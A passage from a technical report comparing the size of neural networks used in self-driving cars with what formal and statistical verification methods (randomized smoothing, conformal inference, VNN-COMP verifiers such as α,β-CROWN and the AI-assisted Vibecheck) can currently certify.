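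Others in the industry also favor larger models. In March 2026 He Xiaopeng, XPeng's chief executive, said that small end-to-end models had reached their ceiling, according to GMT8 Press (2026). Vanhoucke reports in the Waymo slides *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* that performance improves with model size, training data and the computing used at runtime.

NVIDIA's own results are more mixed. Its open models grew from 10 billion parameters in January 2026 to 34 billion in August. The path error in the table is the average distance in metres, over 6.4 seconds, between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths. The simulation score comes from NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim, where the model's actions affect what happens next.

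| Model | Parameters | Path error | Simulation score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 Nano | 10 billion | 1.22 m | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | 10 billion | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The gain between the two 10-billion-parameter models is much larger than the gain from more than tripling the size. NVIDIA trained the 1.5 version further with reinforcement learning, which probably explains much of the first gain. The larger model also answers questions and labels data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a driving network needs tens of billions of parameters to plan a path well, and a smaller network would be easier to verify.

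### What the onboard chips allow

Where a company doesn't give its network's size, the computer in the car puts a rough upper limit on it, because the network has to fit in memory and the chip has to read its weights fast enough. Electrek (2026) gives memory speeds for three common chips. The table assumes that each weight takes one byte and that the chip reads all the weights once every 0.1 seconds, which is about the 99-millisecond response time NVIDIA measured for *Alpamayo-R1* in road tests.

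| Chip | Memory | Memory speed | Weights that fit | Weights readable in 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla AI4 | 32 GB | 384 GB/s | 32 billion | 38 billion |
| NVIDIA Orin | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 64 billion | 20 billion |
| NVIDIA Thor | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 64 billion | 27 billion |

These ceilings are loose because other programs and the network's intermediate results also take up memory. Four-bit weights would double every ceiling, and a faster control rate would lower the figures in the last column. Tesla's 10 billion parameters and Li Auto's 3.2 billion both fit comfortably. XPeng claims that its Turing chip can run models of 30 billion parameters, far more than the roughly 7 billion that its other statements suggest.

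Arithmetic speed is a tighter limit. IT之家 cites an estimate of 300 to 500 TOPS (trillions of operations per second) for AI4. A transformer that applies every weight to every token needs about two operations per weight, or 20 billion per token for a network of 10 billion parameters. At 20 decisions a second, AI4 could then process 750 to 1,250 tokens per decision. ViT-Base uses 196 tokens for one small image, so one such image from each of a Tesla's eight cameras would take 1,568.

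Tesla must therefore compress its images heavily, reuse results from earlier frames, or run only part of the network on each token. A mixture-of-experts design does the last of these by sending each token through a few of many parallel blocks. Li Auto's newer model, MindVLA-o1, uses this design (Internet Info Agency, 2026). The choice of blocks adds another switch for a verifier to handle. If that choice can change within the input set, the verifier has to cover each possible block, including ones that a given image would never reach.

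### From camera images to a path

Alpamayo 2 Super is a good example because NVIDIA has published how it works. Tesla's and Waymo's networks may differ in every detail.

1. The model receives four recent frames from each of up to seven cameras, along with the car's recent motion and, if wanted, a text instruction such as a turn.
2. Encoders turn all of this into tokens.
3. A transformer with 32 billion parameters, the reasoner, generates a short text that links what is on the road to a driving decision.
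4. A second network with 2.3 billion parameters, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds. The result is 64 pairs of numbers, each an acceleration a and a curvature κ for a tenth of a second.
5. Simple equations of motion turn the pairs into 64 positions, which cover the next 6.4 seconds.

The last step, in simplified form, updates the speed v, the heading θ and the position (x, y):

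v′ = v + 0.1a

θ′ = θ + 0.1vκ

x′ = x + 0.1v cos θ

y′ = y + 0.1v sin θ

This design guarantees a path that a car could roughly follow, with no sideways jumps. It also makes the sideways effect of a small curvature error grow along the path. At 20 metres per second the path is 128 metres long. A constant error of 0.001 per metre, the curvature of a bend with a radius of one kilometre, moves the end of the path sideways by 0.001 × 128² / 2, or about 8 metres. To show that a constant error moves the end by at most half a metre, a verifier would have to bound that error to about 0.00006 per metre.

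The action expert starts from 128 random values, which create a separate problem. They are drawn from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so a proof has to cut the distribution off somewhere. If each value may range from −4 to 4, the proof covers about 99.2% of random starts. The refinement then applies the 2.3-billion-parameter network ten times, and the bounds can widen each time, as they do over the control steps of a closed loop.

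The text is harder to verify, because the model picks each token at random from the likely candidates, and each choice affects everything after it. Even with only two candidates at each of 30 positions, there are about a billion possible texts, and a verifier would need a bound that holds for all of them. A model that generates no text avoids this problem. According to T3, XPeng's VLA 2.0 goes straight from camera images to driving commands.

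### Specifications for a path

The easiest property to state is a limit on the output, for example that the car never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. One line of ordinary code after the network can enforce this limit by clipping the output, so no verifier is needed, whatever the network's size.

Local robustness is also easy to state, but the number of inputs makes it hard to verify. For a given set of camera images, changing each pixel value by up to one step must not move any of the 64 positions by more than half a metre. The cameras in NVIDIA's public driving dataset record at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so 28 colour images contain 174 million values, about 18,500 times as many as can vary in the TinyImageNet benchmark. Storing one linear bound would take 0.7 GB, so a 24 GB card could hold 34 of them. Shrinking the images to a tenth of their pixels would still leave 17 million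 inputs.

Such a proof would also be of limited use, since it covers one scene at a time and doesn't establish that the original path was safe. A safety engineer wants a guarantee closer to "the path never runs into a stopped vehicle". Proving that would require an image generator like those in the braking studies, which covered only a single small camera. A generator for seven cameras would probably have far more parameters than any network verified so far.

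### Verifying the checker instead of the driver

Some systems check the path after the driving network proposes it. In openpilot, the panda microcontroller does a simple form of this. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a much more ambitious version, a separate onboard layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path violates either or risks a collision. Waymo doesn't give the layer's size.

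A checker is a promising thing to verify because it can read a short list of objects instead of millions of pixels. With a hand-written rule, the proof can be very short. Let d be the distance to a stationary obstacle, v the car's speed and b a deceleration that its brakes can always reach, and define

B = v²/(2b) − d

If B is at most zero, the car can still stop in time. Under full braking, v²/(2b) and d both fall at the rate v, so B doesn't change. A checker that orders full braking before B rises above zero therefore prevents the collision, whatever path the network proposes. B is a barrier certificate, and it doesn't depend on the size of the driving network.

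The checker acts at intervals, so it has to look one interval ahead. Suppose a car with b = 6 is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the network proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for the next 0.1 seconds. The car would cover 2.0 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second. It would then need another 34.0 metres to stop, so the checker should accept the proposal only if the obstacle is at least 36.0 metres away.

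Real traffic is harder, because other cars move and braking hard on a motorway can cause a crash. That may be why Waymo's layer is "AI-based". It uses reinforcement learning and reasoning modelled on generative AI, so at least part of it is probably a neural network. The short proof above doesn't apply to it.

A verifier could still be given a sensible specification for such a network. Suppose it reads the 64 positions of the path, which are 128 numbers, and the position, length and width of ten stationary objects, which are another 40. For position i on the path and object j, the input set contains every scene in which the point (x_i, y_i) lies inside the object:

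|x_i − X_j| ≤ L_j/2 and |y_i − Y_j| ≤ W_j/2

The checker has to reject the path for every input in the set. If the objects line up with the axes, all the conditions are linear, so existing tools can handle them. The 64 positions and ten objects give 640 instances, each with only 168 varying inputs, far fewer than in an image problem. But the input ranges are much wider than in local robustness, because the set covers every scene in which the path hits that object, so a large share of the neurons could be unstable. Nobody can say whether the proof is feasible without knowing the network's size and design.

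The specification should also require the verifier to prove that the checker accepts paths that keep a generous distance from everything. Without this requirement, a checker that rejects every path would pass all 640 instances and leave the car unable to move.

Neither half covers an object missing from the list. Waymo calls its checking layer independent, but in its 2025 description, the same decoder produces both the planned paths and signals for checking them, using the same sensor encoders. If those encoders miss a pedestrian and the checker has no other source, it will check the path against a scene without the pedestrian and find nothing wrong, even if it works correctly.

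## Statistical guarantees for large networks

Verifiers that must bound every neuron cannot handle a driving network with several billion parameters. Some methods instead run the network thousands of times on randomly changed inputs and calculate what the outputs imply about other inputs. The network's design affects only how long each run takes, so a transformer is no harder to handle than a plain ReLU network. But the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. It also covers less than a proof would, and the two main methods, randomized smoothing and conformal inference, differ in what they leave out.

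### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from an existing one, f. For an image x, g returns the class that f gives most often when independent random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, is added to each pixel value. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far an attacker would have to move x before g's answer could change. They measured distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

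Suppose f gives class A to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, and the attacker moves the image by a distance d. The whole cloud of noisy copies then moves by d. Let t be a copy's position along the direction of the attack, measured from x. The move multiplies the probability of a copy at t by

exp((2td − d²) / (2σ²))

which rises with t. Class A therefore loses most if f gives it to the copies with the lowest t, up to the share p, and gives another class to all the rest. That worst-case f has a flat boundary at t = σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. After the attack, t varies around d instead of 0, so the share of class A falls to

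Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This stays above one half as long as d/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(p), so g cannot change its answer within the radius

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Any other f leaves class A with at least as large a share, which is why the radius holds whatever network f is.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. An attack of length 0.3 can reduce the share of class A to no lower than 75%, and reducing it to 50% takes an attack of length at least 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of 163 steps (out of 255) to a single value, or 0.4 of a step to each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph. Covering a change of one full step to every value, the kind of change that competition specifications often allow, would require a radius of 1.52.

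### Samples, time and accuracy

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to pick the likely class and 100,000 fresh ones to count how often f returns it. They then calculate a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence and put it into the formula. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 0.63, close to the 0.64 it would be if p were known to be exactly 0.9. If 90 of only 100 copies agreed, it would be 0.38. Even when all 100,000 agree, the lower limit on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ.

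The ImageNet classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard design with about 26 million parameters. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, or about a millisecond per run of the network.

| Noise σ | Standard accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 (probably 1.00) | 57% (probably 44%) | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

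(The row for radius 2.0 probably contains a slip. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, no radius above 1.9 is possible.)

In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified a much larger system by putting a diffusion model, which removes the noise, in front of an ordinary image classifier. The two networks have 552 million and 305 million parameters, a combined size close to that of openpilot's 880-million-parameter model. Together they reached a certified accuracy of 71% at radius 0.5, up from 49% for the ResNet-50.

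Recent work tries to cut the number of runs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network near the image, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10 it reports a certified accuracy of 81% at a radius of 3.0, compared with 29% for an earlier smoothing method. The radius is the sum of the sizes of the changes to pixel values, so 3.0 would let an attacker turn three values from 0 to 1. The comparison needs some caution because the linear approximation can be wrong and the certificate is only as reliable as the bound on that error, whereas the 2019 theorem assumes nothing about the network.

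Certification can happen in advance, but a product has to run g for every decision. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per image and classified 65% of ImageNet images correctly. The program abstained when no class led clearly enough, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can force it to abstain. Openpilot's driving network has up to 50 milliseconds for each run, so 100 runs in sequence could take 5 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres.

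### Conformal inference

Conformal inference asks where the output will land if someone draws an input at random from a given set. The documentation of NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, explains the method in VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Choose the input set, such as all permitted changes to one image, and a distribution over it.
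2. Run the network on some random inputs and record, for each output k, the average c_k and the largest deviation τ_k.
3. Run it on m fresh random inputs and give each run one score, the largest value of |y_k − c_k| / τ_k over all outputs.
4. Sort the scores and take one near the top, for example the second largest. Call it R*.
5. The output set is the box in which every output k lies within τ_k·R* of c_k.

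With m = 8,000, the second-largest score leaves one run outside the box. If the box really missed more than 0.1% of random inputs, one miss or none in 8,000 runs would be unlikely. The chance is at most

0.999^8000 + 8,000 × 0.001 × 0.999^7999 = 0.003

With 99.7% confidence, the box contains the outputs of at least 99.9% of random inputs (the coverage). Because each run has a single score for all its outputs, the guarantee applies to all the outputs together.

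That matters for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, for instance as road or pedestrian. A method that certifies each of 691,200 pixels separately must keep the chance of error per pixel near one in a billion to have 99.9% confidence in the whole image. But plain boxes get loose when there are millions of outputs. In *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2025), Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues therefore train a small ReLU network to imitate the large one on the input set. NNV bounds the small network's outputs in the ordinary way. Conformal inference then covers only the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is much smaller than the outputs themselves. The final set is the sum of the small network's output set and the set covering the difference.

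NNV runs out of memory or time on the small network when many pixels may change. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group on the same networks, replaces the small network with a step that moves each output to the nearest point in the region spanned by about 4,000 sampled outputs. That region is known in advance, whatever the inputs were.

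| Network and images | Parameters | Input values | Output values | Coverage | Confidence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet, eye scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 92,416 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 9.8 min |
| UNet, chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 262,144 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.6 min |
| BiSeNet, street scenes | 12.5 million | 2.1 million | 8.3 million | 99.9% | 99.7% | 18.3 min |
| HRNetV2, street scenes | 65.9 million | 6.3 million | 2.5 million | 99% | 99.7% | 3.5 min |

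The last row uses the plain box and only 921 runs. On the other three networks, α,β-CROWN and NNV's ordinary analysis ran out of memory on the same machine, which had 48 GB of graphics memory. To test one BiSeNet result, Hashemi and colleagues drew a million more inputs. About three per million outputs fell outside the guaranteed set, compared with the 1,000 per million that the guarantee allows. The sampled outputs covered about 53% of the set's width.

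Smoothing also works for segmentation. Hashemi and colleagues compared the two approaches on HRNetV2, and the table gives the share of pixels that each method could not certify.

| Radius | Smoothing (SegCertify) | Smoothing (AdaptiveCertify) | Conformal box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

The conformal figures look far better, mostly because covering random images within the radius, as the conformal box does, is easier than covering the worst one, as smoothing must. A random change of length 0.82, spread over 6.3 million values, alters each by less than a tenth of a step on the 0 to 255 scale, too little for an ordinary image file to record. That would explain why the last column hardly changes when the radius grows fivefold. In slides from April 2026, ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, still described smoothing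 as the only way to certify pixel labels on big segmentation networks. The conformal results don't contradict this for worst-case changes.

### Statistical answers in NNV and n2v

NNV and its Python successor n2v both have a conformal mode, and both entered VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues do not say which of the tools' answers came from this mode. The rules have no separate category for such answers, so a statistical "unsat" scores like a proof. Under the penalty rule, reporting one raises a tool's expected score whenever the chance that another tool finds a counterexample is below 1 in 16. Neither tool appears on the list of incorrect results, but NNV's 1,028 reported proofs in the regular track and n2v's 632 may include some statistical ones.

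*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) tests the mode on three of the 72 specifications for the competition's small YOLO detector. Using 9,230 runs per specification, NNV reported that all three hold, with 99.9% coverage and 99.9% confidence, in 111 to 132 seconds. The paper states that the output set may omit the outputs of some inputs. The example shows that the software works, but it doesn't extend what tools can verify, since α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances outright.

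Sampling can also speed up an ordinary verifier. Marzari's *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* estimates the range of values inside the network from random runs and uses these narrower ranges in bound propagation, so fewer neurons are treated as unstable. If a rare input pushes a neuron outside its sampled range, the final bound can be wrong, so soundness also becomes probabilistic.

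### What each guarantee covers

| | Sound verifier | Randomized smoothing | Conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which network | The original f | The smoothed classifier g | The original f |
| Which inputs | Every input in the set | Every input within the radius | All but a small share of random inputs |
| Assumed distribution of inputs | None | None | Yes |
| Chance that the certificate is false | None, apart from software and rounding errors | At most 0.1% in Cohen and colleagues' tests | At most 0.3% in Hashemi and colleagues' tests |

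A smoothing certificate gives no guarantee about a single run of f on a clean image, which is how companies normally run their networks. VeriVITAL points out that shrinking the noise to zero would make g the same as f, but the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p) would then also be zero.

A conformal certificate does concern f, but it can be correct while the property is false. Suppose a network has ten inputs between 0 and 1 and fails only when all ten are above 0.9. A uniformly random input has a one in ten billion chance of causing the failure, so 9,230 runs will almost certainly miss it, and the claim of 99.9% coverage is still true. An attacker who follows the gradient of the network's output could find the failure in a few steps.

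### Is a probability enough?

Hashemi and colleagues defend their method as strong assurance where deterministic proofs are infeasible. Engineers also accept failure rates for brakes and sensors, and verifiers themselves make errors. At VNN-COMP 2026, NeuralSAT had 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples and 2,637 solved instances, a rate far higher than one in a thousand.

*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and that thousands of runs per image take too much computation. The first objection seems weak, because when all copies agree, cutting the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many runs for the same radius. The computation needed to run g remains an obstacle. *LipNeXt* instead limits how much a network can stretch the distance between two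 inputs. If no layer stretches distances and the top class leads by a score of m, the answer cannot change within a distance of m/√2 from the input, so a single run gives a deterministic certificate. The paper scales this approach to billion-parameter models, but the limit has to be part of the network's design and training.

Raising conformal coverage takes many more runs than raising confidence. The number of runs is inversely proportional to the allowed failure rate, so a guarantee that needs 9,230 runs at a failure rate of one in a thousand needs about 9 billion at one in a billion. At a millisecond per run, that is more than 100 days for a single image.

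The assumed distribution is harder to fix with more computation. Uniform noise may be a fair model of a slightly faulty sensor, but it doesn't describe an attacker, or the reflections that made the racing cars crash. For future work, Hashemi and colleagues suggest a robust form of conformal inference that allows for the worst distribution near the assumed one. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* uses conformal calibration to control prediction errors in deployed navigation systems, again treating the network as a black box. If the calibration images come from the roads where the vehicle will drive, this guarantee is closer to what a safety engineer needs than a guarantee about noise around a single photograph. It would stop applying if conditions changed, for example if it snowed and the calibration images contained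 no snow.

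## Whether the gap is closing or widening

The gap has nearly closed for small networks with few inputs but is widening for the networks that drive cars. Verifiers now solve in seconds some problems that took days in 2017. But the largest network in the verification competition VNN-COMP has had 138 million parameters since 2022, while Tesla's in-car network grew from about 1 billion parameters to about 10 billion in roughly a year. These figures may not be representative, because neither the competition's networks nor the carmakers' published numbers are random samples.

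### The cases on one scale

The table lists the main cases in order of size. Where the time column says "limit", the tools had that long for each instance.

| Case | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Guarantee | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 9,347 | 6 starting values | Proof, 5 seconds of flight | Proved | 33 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Proof | 139 proved, 47 falsified | Limit 116 s |
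| Spacecraft docking | 67,586 | 4 | Proof, 40 seconds of flight | Unsolved | |
| Vision transformers | Up to 76,000 | 3,072 | Proof | 123 of 200 proved | Limit 100 s |
| Remaining useful life | 60,000 to 262,000 | Up to 800 | Proof | 45 proved, 17 falsified | Limit about 6 min |
| Braking, grey images | 650,000 per step | 6 per step | Proof about generated images | 6,536 cells proved, 3,464 falsified | 1,043 GPU-hours |
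| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | Proof | None proved, 6 falsified | Limit about 1 h |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Proof | 139 of 200 proved | Limit 100 s |
| CNN-7, certified training | About 17 million | 3,072 | Proof | 66% of test images | Limit 1,000 s |
| Openpilot, on the device | 29 million | At least 196,608 | None published | | |
| HRNetV2, street scenes | 65.9 million | 6.3 million | Statistical | Over 99.9% of pixels | 3.5 min |
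| Two-level lattice networks | Up to 67 million | 2 | Proof | 20 proved, 12 falsified | About 7.5 s for the largest |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 pixel to 150,528 values | Proof | 18 of 18 proved | 9 s to 18 min |
| Diffusion model with classifier | 857 million | 150,528 | Statistical | 71% of test images | |
| Openpilot with a desktop card | 880 million | Not stated | None published | | |
| Tesla FSD v15 | About 10 billion | Not stated | None published | | |

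The largest network with a proof tends to be smaller when more inputs vary. The largest has 67 million parameters with two inputs, about 17 million with 3,072, 7.4 million with 5,376 (the MetaRoom camera benchmark) and 3.6 million with 9,408. There are no proofs with 1.2 million inputs. VGG-16 is an exception, probably because most of its 18 properties let only a few pixels change.

Memory limits explain some of this pattern, but it also depends on which networks people chose to enter. Nobody has entered a 50-million-parameter classifier with every input pixel allowed to change by a visible amount.

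Openpilot's on-device network is within the range of networks that have been verified by proof in parameter count, but not in input size. The guarantees in the two statistical rows are weaker than proofs.

### The competition from year to year

VGG-16 entered VNN-COMP in 2022, and no later edition has had a larger network. The next largest, an image generator with 68 million parameters and a lattice network with 67 million, had both appeared by 2024. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 properties in 2024, proved 17 and falsified one in 2025, and proved all 18 in 2026. The runner-up proved 13 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 16 in 2026.

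The share of instances solved is easiest to compare from 2024 onwards. That year the organisers stopped giving extra points for speed and began to score an extended track of benchmarks that fewer than half the participants had voted for. They have offered the same three machines since then. Nineteen benchmarks appear in all three editions with the same number of instances, 2,836 in total. α,β-CROWN entered all 19 each year and won every time, so its results are the most consistent series.

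| Benchmark | Instances | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine benchmarks, including ACAS Xu and VGG-16 | 1,677 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 42.0% | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 200 | 74.5% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 200 | 87.0% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| CORA's fully connected classifiers | 180 | 87.8% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| MetaRoom camera movement | 100 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
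| YOLO object detector | 72 | 83.3% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Distorted digits | 72 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Power grid networks | 69 | 89.9% | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 100% | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 21 | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |
| All 19 | 2,836 | 91.6% | 92.3% | 93.4% |

α,β-CROWN had already solved nine of the 19 benchmarks completely in 2024, so those can't show any progress. On the other ten its share rose from 79.6% to 81.2% and then 84.0%. That is 51 more instances in two years, and the transformers account for 39 of them.

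The instances also change from year to year. Several tools solved all 62 instances of the remaining-useful-life benchmark in every edition, so its true and false properties can be counted exactly. There were 30 true properties in 2024, 39 in 2025 and 45 in 2026, so the organisers must have drawn new instances. When a tool solves about 75% of 200 random images, chance typically moves the result by about three percentage points. That could explain the rise on CIFAR-100 from 74.5% to 80.0%, but not the 20-point jump on transformers in 2025.

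α,β-CROWN gained a new method that year, Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that the tool has already shown to be safe and tightens the bounds on the rest. Its developers say that it more than halved the running time on Lyapunov functions, the stability certificates for controllers. Kaulen and colleagues don't say whether it also caused the improvement on transformers.

Results on the traffic-sign classifiers got worse. All of α,β-CROWN's answers there are counterexamples, and it found 45, then 43, then 36. Tighter rules may be one reason, since in 2026 the organisers began to require that a counterexample lie exactly inside the permitted input set. They still allow an error of 0.0001 in the network's output, but that hardly helps with the jumps in a binarized network. The property is also less likely to hold in the nine instances left open in 2026, because in the 2024 set even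 the instances that let each pixel move by only one step had counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN's results are a better measure than the top score on a benchmark, which can include disputed proofs. In 2025 NNV led CIFAR-100 with 190 proofs on 200 instances, but α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples on the same 200, so their results must conflict on at least 19 instances. Kaulen and colleagues scored that edition twice. NNV kept first place when they required a counterexample to violate the property exactly on their own machine, but it received 19 penalties and a benchmark score of zero when they allowed a rounding error of one millionth. The disputed proofs may have come from NNV's statistical mode.

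### Growth per year

A yearly growth factor makes series of different lengths comparable. It is

(later size / earlier size)^(1 / years)

so a network that grows from 10 to 40 million parameters in two years has a factor of 2.

| Series | Earlier | Later | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network with a proof in VNN-COMP | 138 million (2022) | 138 million (2026) | 1.00 |
| Largest controller in the closed-loop competition | 61,601 (2019) | 67,586 (2026) | 1.01 |
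| Largest camera-based loop with proofs, per control step | 203,000 (2021) | 5.7 million (2024) | 3.0 |
| Openpilot, on the device | 11 to 14 million (2022) | 29 million (2026) | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Openpilot, largest model on sale | 11 to 14 million (2022) | 880 million (2026) | 2.8 to 3.0 |
| Tesla FSD | About 1 billion (October 2025) | About 10 billion (November 2026) | About 8 |

The camera-based loops are the only case where networks with proofs have grown as fast as deployed networks. However, the growth factor of 3.0 comes from two studies of different tasks, and in both of them the generator that replaces the camera makes up most of the network. No larger loop has been verified since 2024, and extending the period to 2026 lowers the factor to 1.9.

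Tesla's growth factor, which is based on executives' remarks, can't continue for long on the same hardware. Another year at that rate would produce a network of about 80 billion parameters, but the 32 GB of memory in Tesla's AI4 computer can hold at most 64 billion, even at four bits each. Openpilot's on-device network, whose files outsiders can inspect, grew much more slowly.

Even so, slow growth in deployed networks is enough to widen the gap when the networks that verification tools can handle aren't growing. Tesla's network is now about 72 times the size of VGG-16. The competition's record would have to grow by a factor of 2.4 every year to reach 10 billion parameters in five years, and that would close the gap only if carmakers' networks stopped growing.

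The number of inputs has changed less. The TinyImageNet benchmark has had the same number of inputs since 2022, when openpilot's network took 42 times as many. The ratio is now between 21 and 84, depending on how many frames openpilot's network stacks, so by this measure the gap could have halved or doubled.

### ACAS Xu, the same networks since 2017

Progress looks very different when the networks stay the same. The 45 ACAS Xu networks date from the 2017 work on the verifier Reluplex, and each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the state of two aircraft, and the smallest of five outputs determines which turn the system advises. Tools check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on a single network each, for a total of 186 instances.

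According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 186 instances now have a total time limit of six hours, or 116 seconds each. In 2024, only α,β-CROWN solved all of them. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum did, and in 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT did.

An instance that took a full day in 2017 therefore runs at least 745 times faster today (86,400 seconds divided by 116), a factor of at least 2.1 per year over nine years. The speed-up is probably much larger, since PyRAT needed only 1 to 6 seconds on each of the first 55 instances in 2026. Some of the speed-up comes from graphics cards, and some from developers having had nine years to tune their tools on the same 186 instances.

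The same speed-up would not by itself let a tool handle much larger networks. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so in the worst case a tool that is 745 times faster can handle only nine more unstable neurons.

With the original questions solved, researchers have started to ask harder ones about the same networks. The 2026 edition had two new ACAS Xu benchmarks of 50 instances each, both written in VNN-LIB 2.0. One is named "isomorphic", which suggests that it compares the outputs of two networks. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its properties and falsified four, while PyRAT, the runner-up, solved 40. The other tests monotonicity, and four tools falsified all 50 of its properties.

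### Industrial networks within reach

Some networks that companies want to use are already small enough to verify. Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier, contributed three that use measurements from several sensors over time to estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part such as a bearing. An airline could use the estimate to replace parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, 400 to 800 inputs, one output and only ReLU neurons.

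The properties are ones an engineer would want:

- Robustness: the estimate must stay close to its original value when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: when the readings shift by 5% to 20% in one direction, the estimate must not move the wrong way.
- If-then rules: when the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

Four tools solved all 62 instances in 2024, six did in 2025 and seven in 2026. This success didn't require shrinking the network to suit the verifier. The task is easier than driving, though, because an engineer can write down what a sensor reading means and the robustness properties vary at most 16 inputs at a time. Collins Aerospace presents these networks as a realistic case for future avionics, so they may not be in service.

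The power grid benchmark is a harder example. Grid operators regularly solve an optimisation problem to decide how much each power station should generate, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos trained networks to predict the solution. The networks have up to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs. A verifier must show that a predicted solution never breaks physical limits, such as the capacity of a transmission line, by more than a set tolerance.

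Checking those limits involves sines, cosines and products, which the proposers had to build into the network. Two tools proved at least one of these properties in 2024, and seven did in 2026. α,β-CROWN solved 62 instances in 2024 and 68 out of 69 in 2026. Support for operations other than ReLU has spread beyond the leading tool. On the vision transformers, two tools solved instances in 2024 and six reported solutions in 2026, although ACT's 200 proofs are doubtful.

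### Vibecheck

In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN came first with 2344.0 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2278.6 and PyRAT with 1813.6. α,β-CROWN builds on research papers going back to 2018, while Vibecheck came from two months of AI-assisted coding, mostly with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8.

Vibecheck scored 65.4 points less than α,β-CROWN. More than half of that deficit comes from the traffic-sign classifiers, where Vibecheck found fewer counterexamples. It also scored lower on VGG-16 and on the classifiers with certified training. The deficit would have been larger if α,β-CROWN had not given one wrong answer on SoundnessBench. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the competition.

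Most of the verifier's methods were already public. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, tuned ReLU slopes and integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards, which its developers describe as "maybe new". It solved more instances than α,β-CROWN on only one regular benchmark, TinyImageNet, and by a single instance, so it hardly extends what tools can do.

Vibecheck is good evidence that building a strong verifier has become cheap. A company with an unusual network could now afford a verifier made for that network. AI coding assistants are also well suited to this work, because earlier editions supply thousands of test problems and anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. Proofs are harder to check, as the doubts about ACT's answers show.

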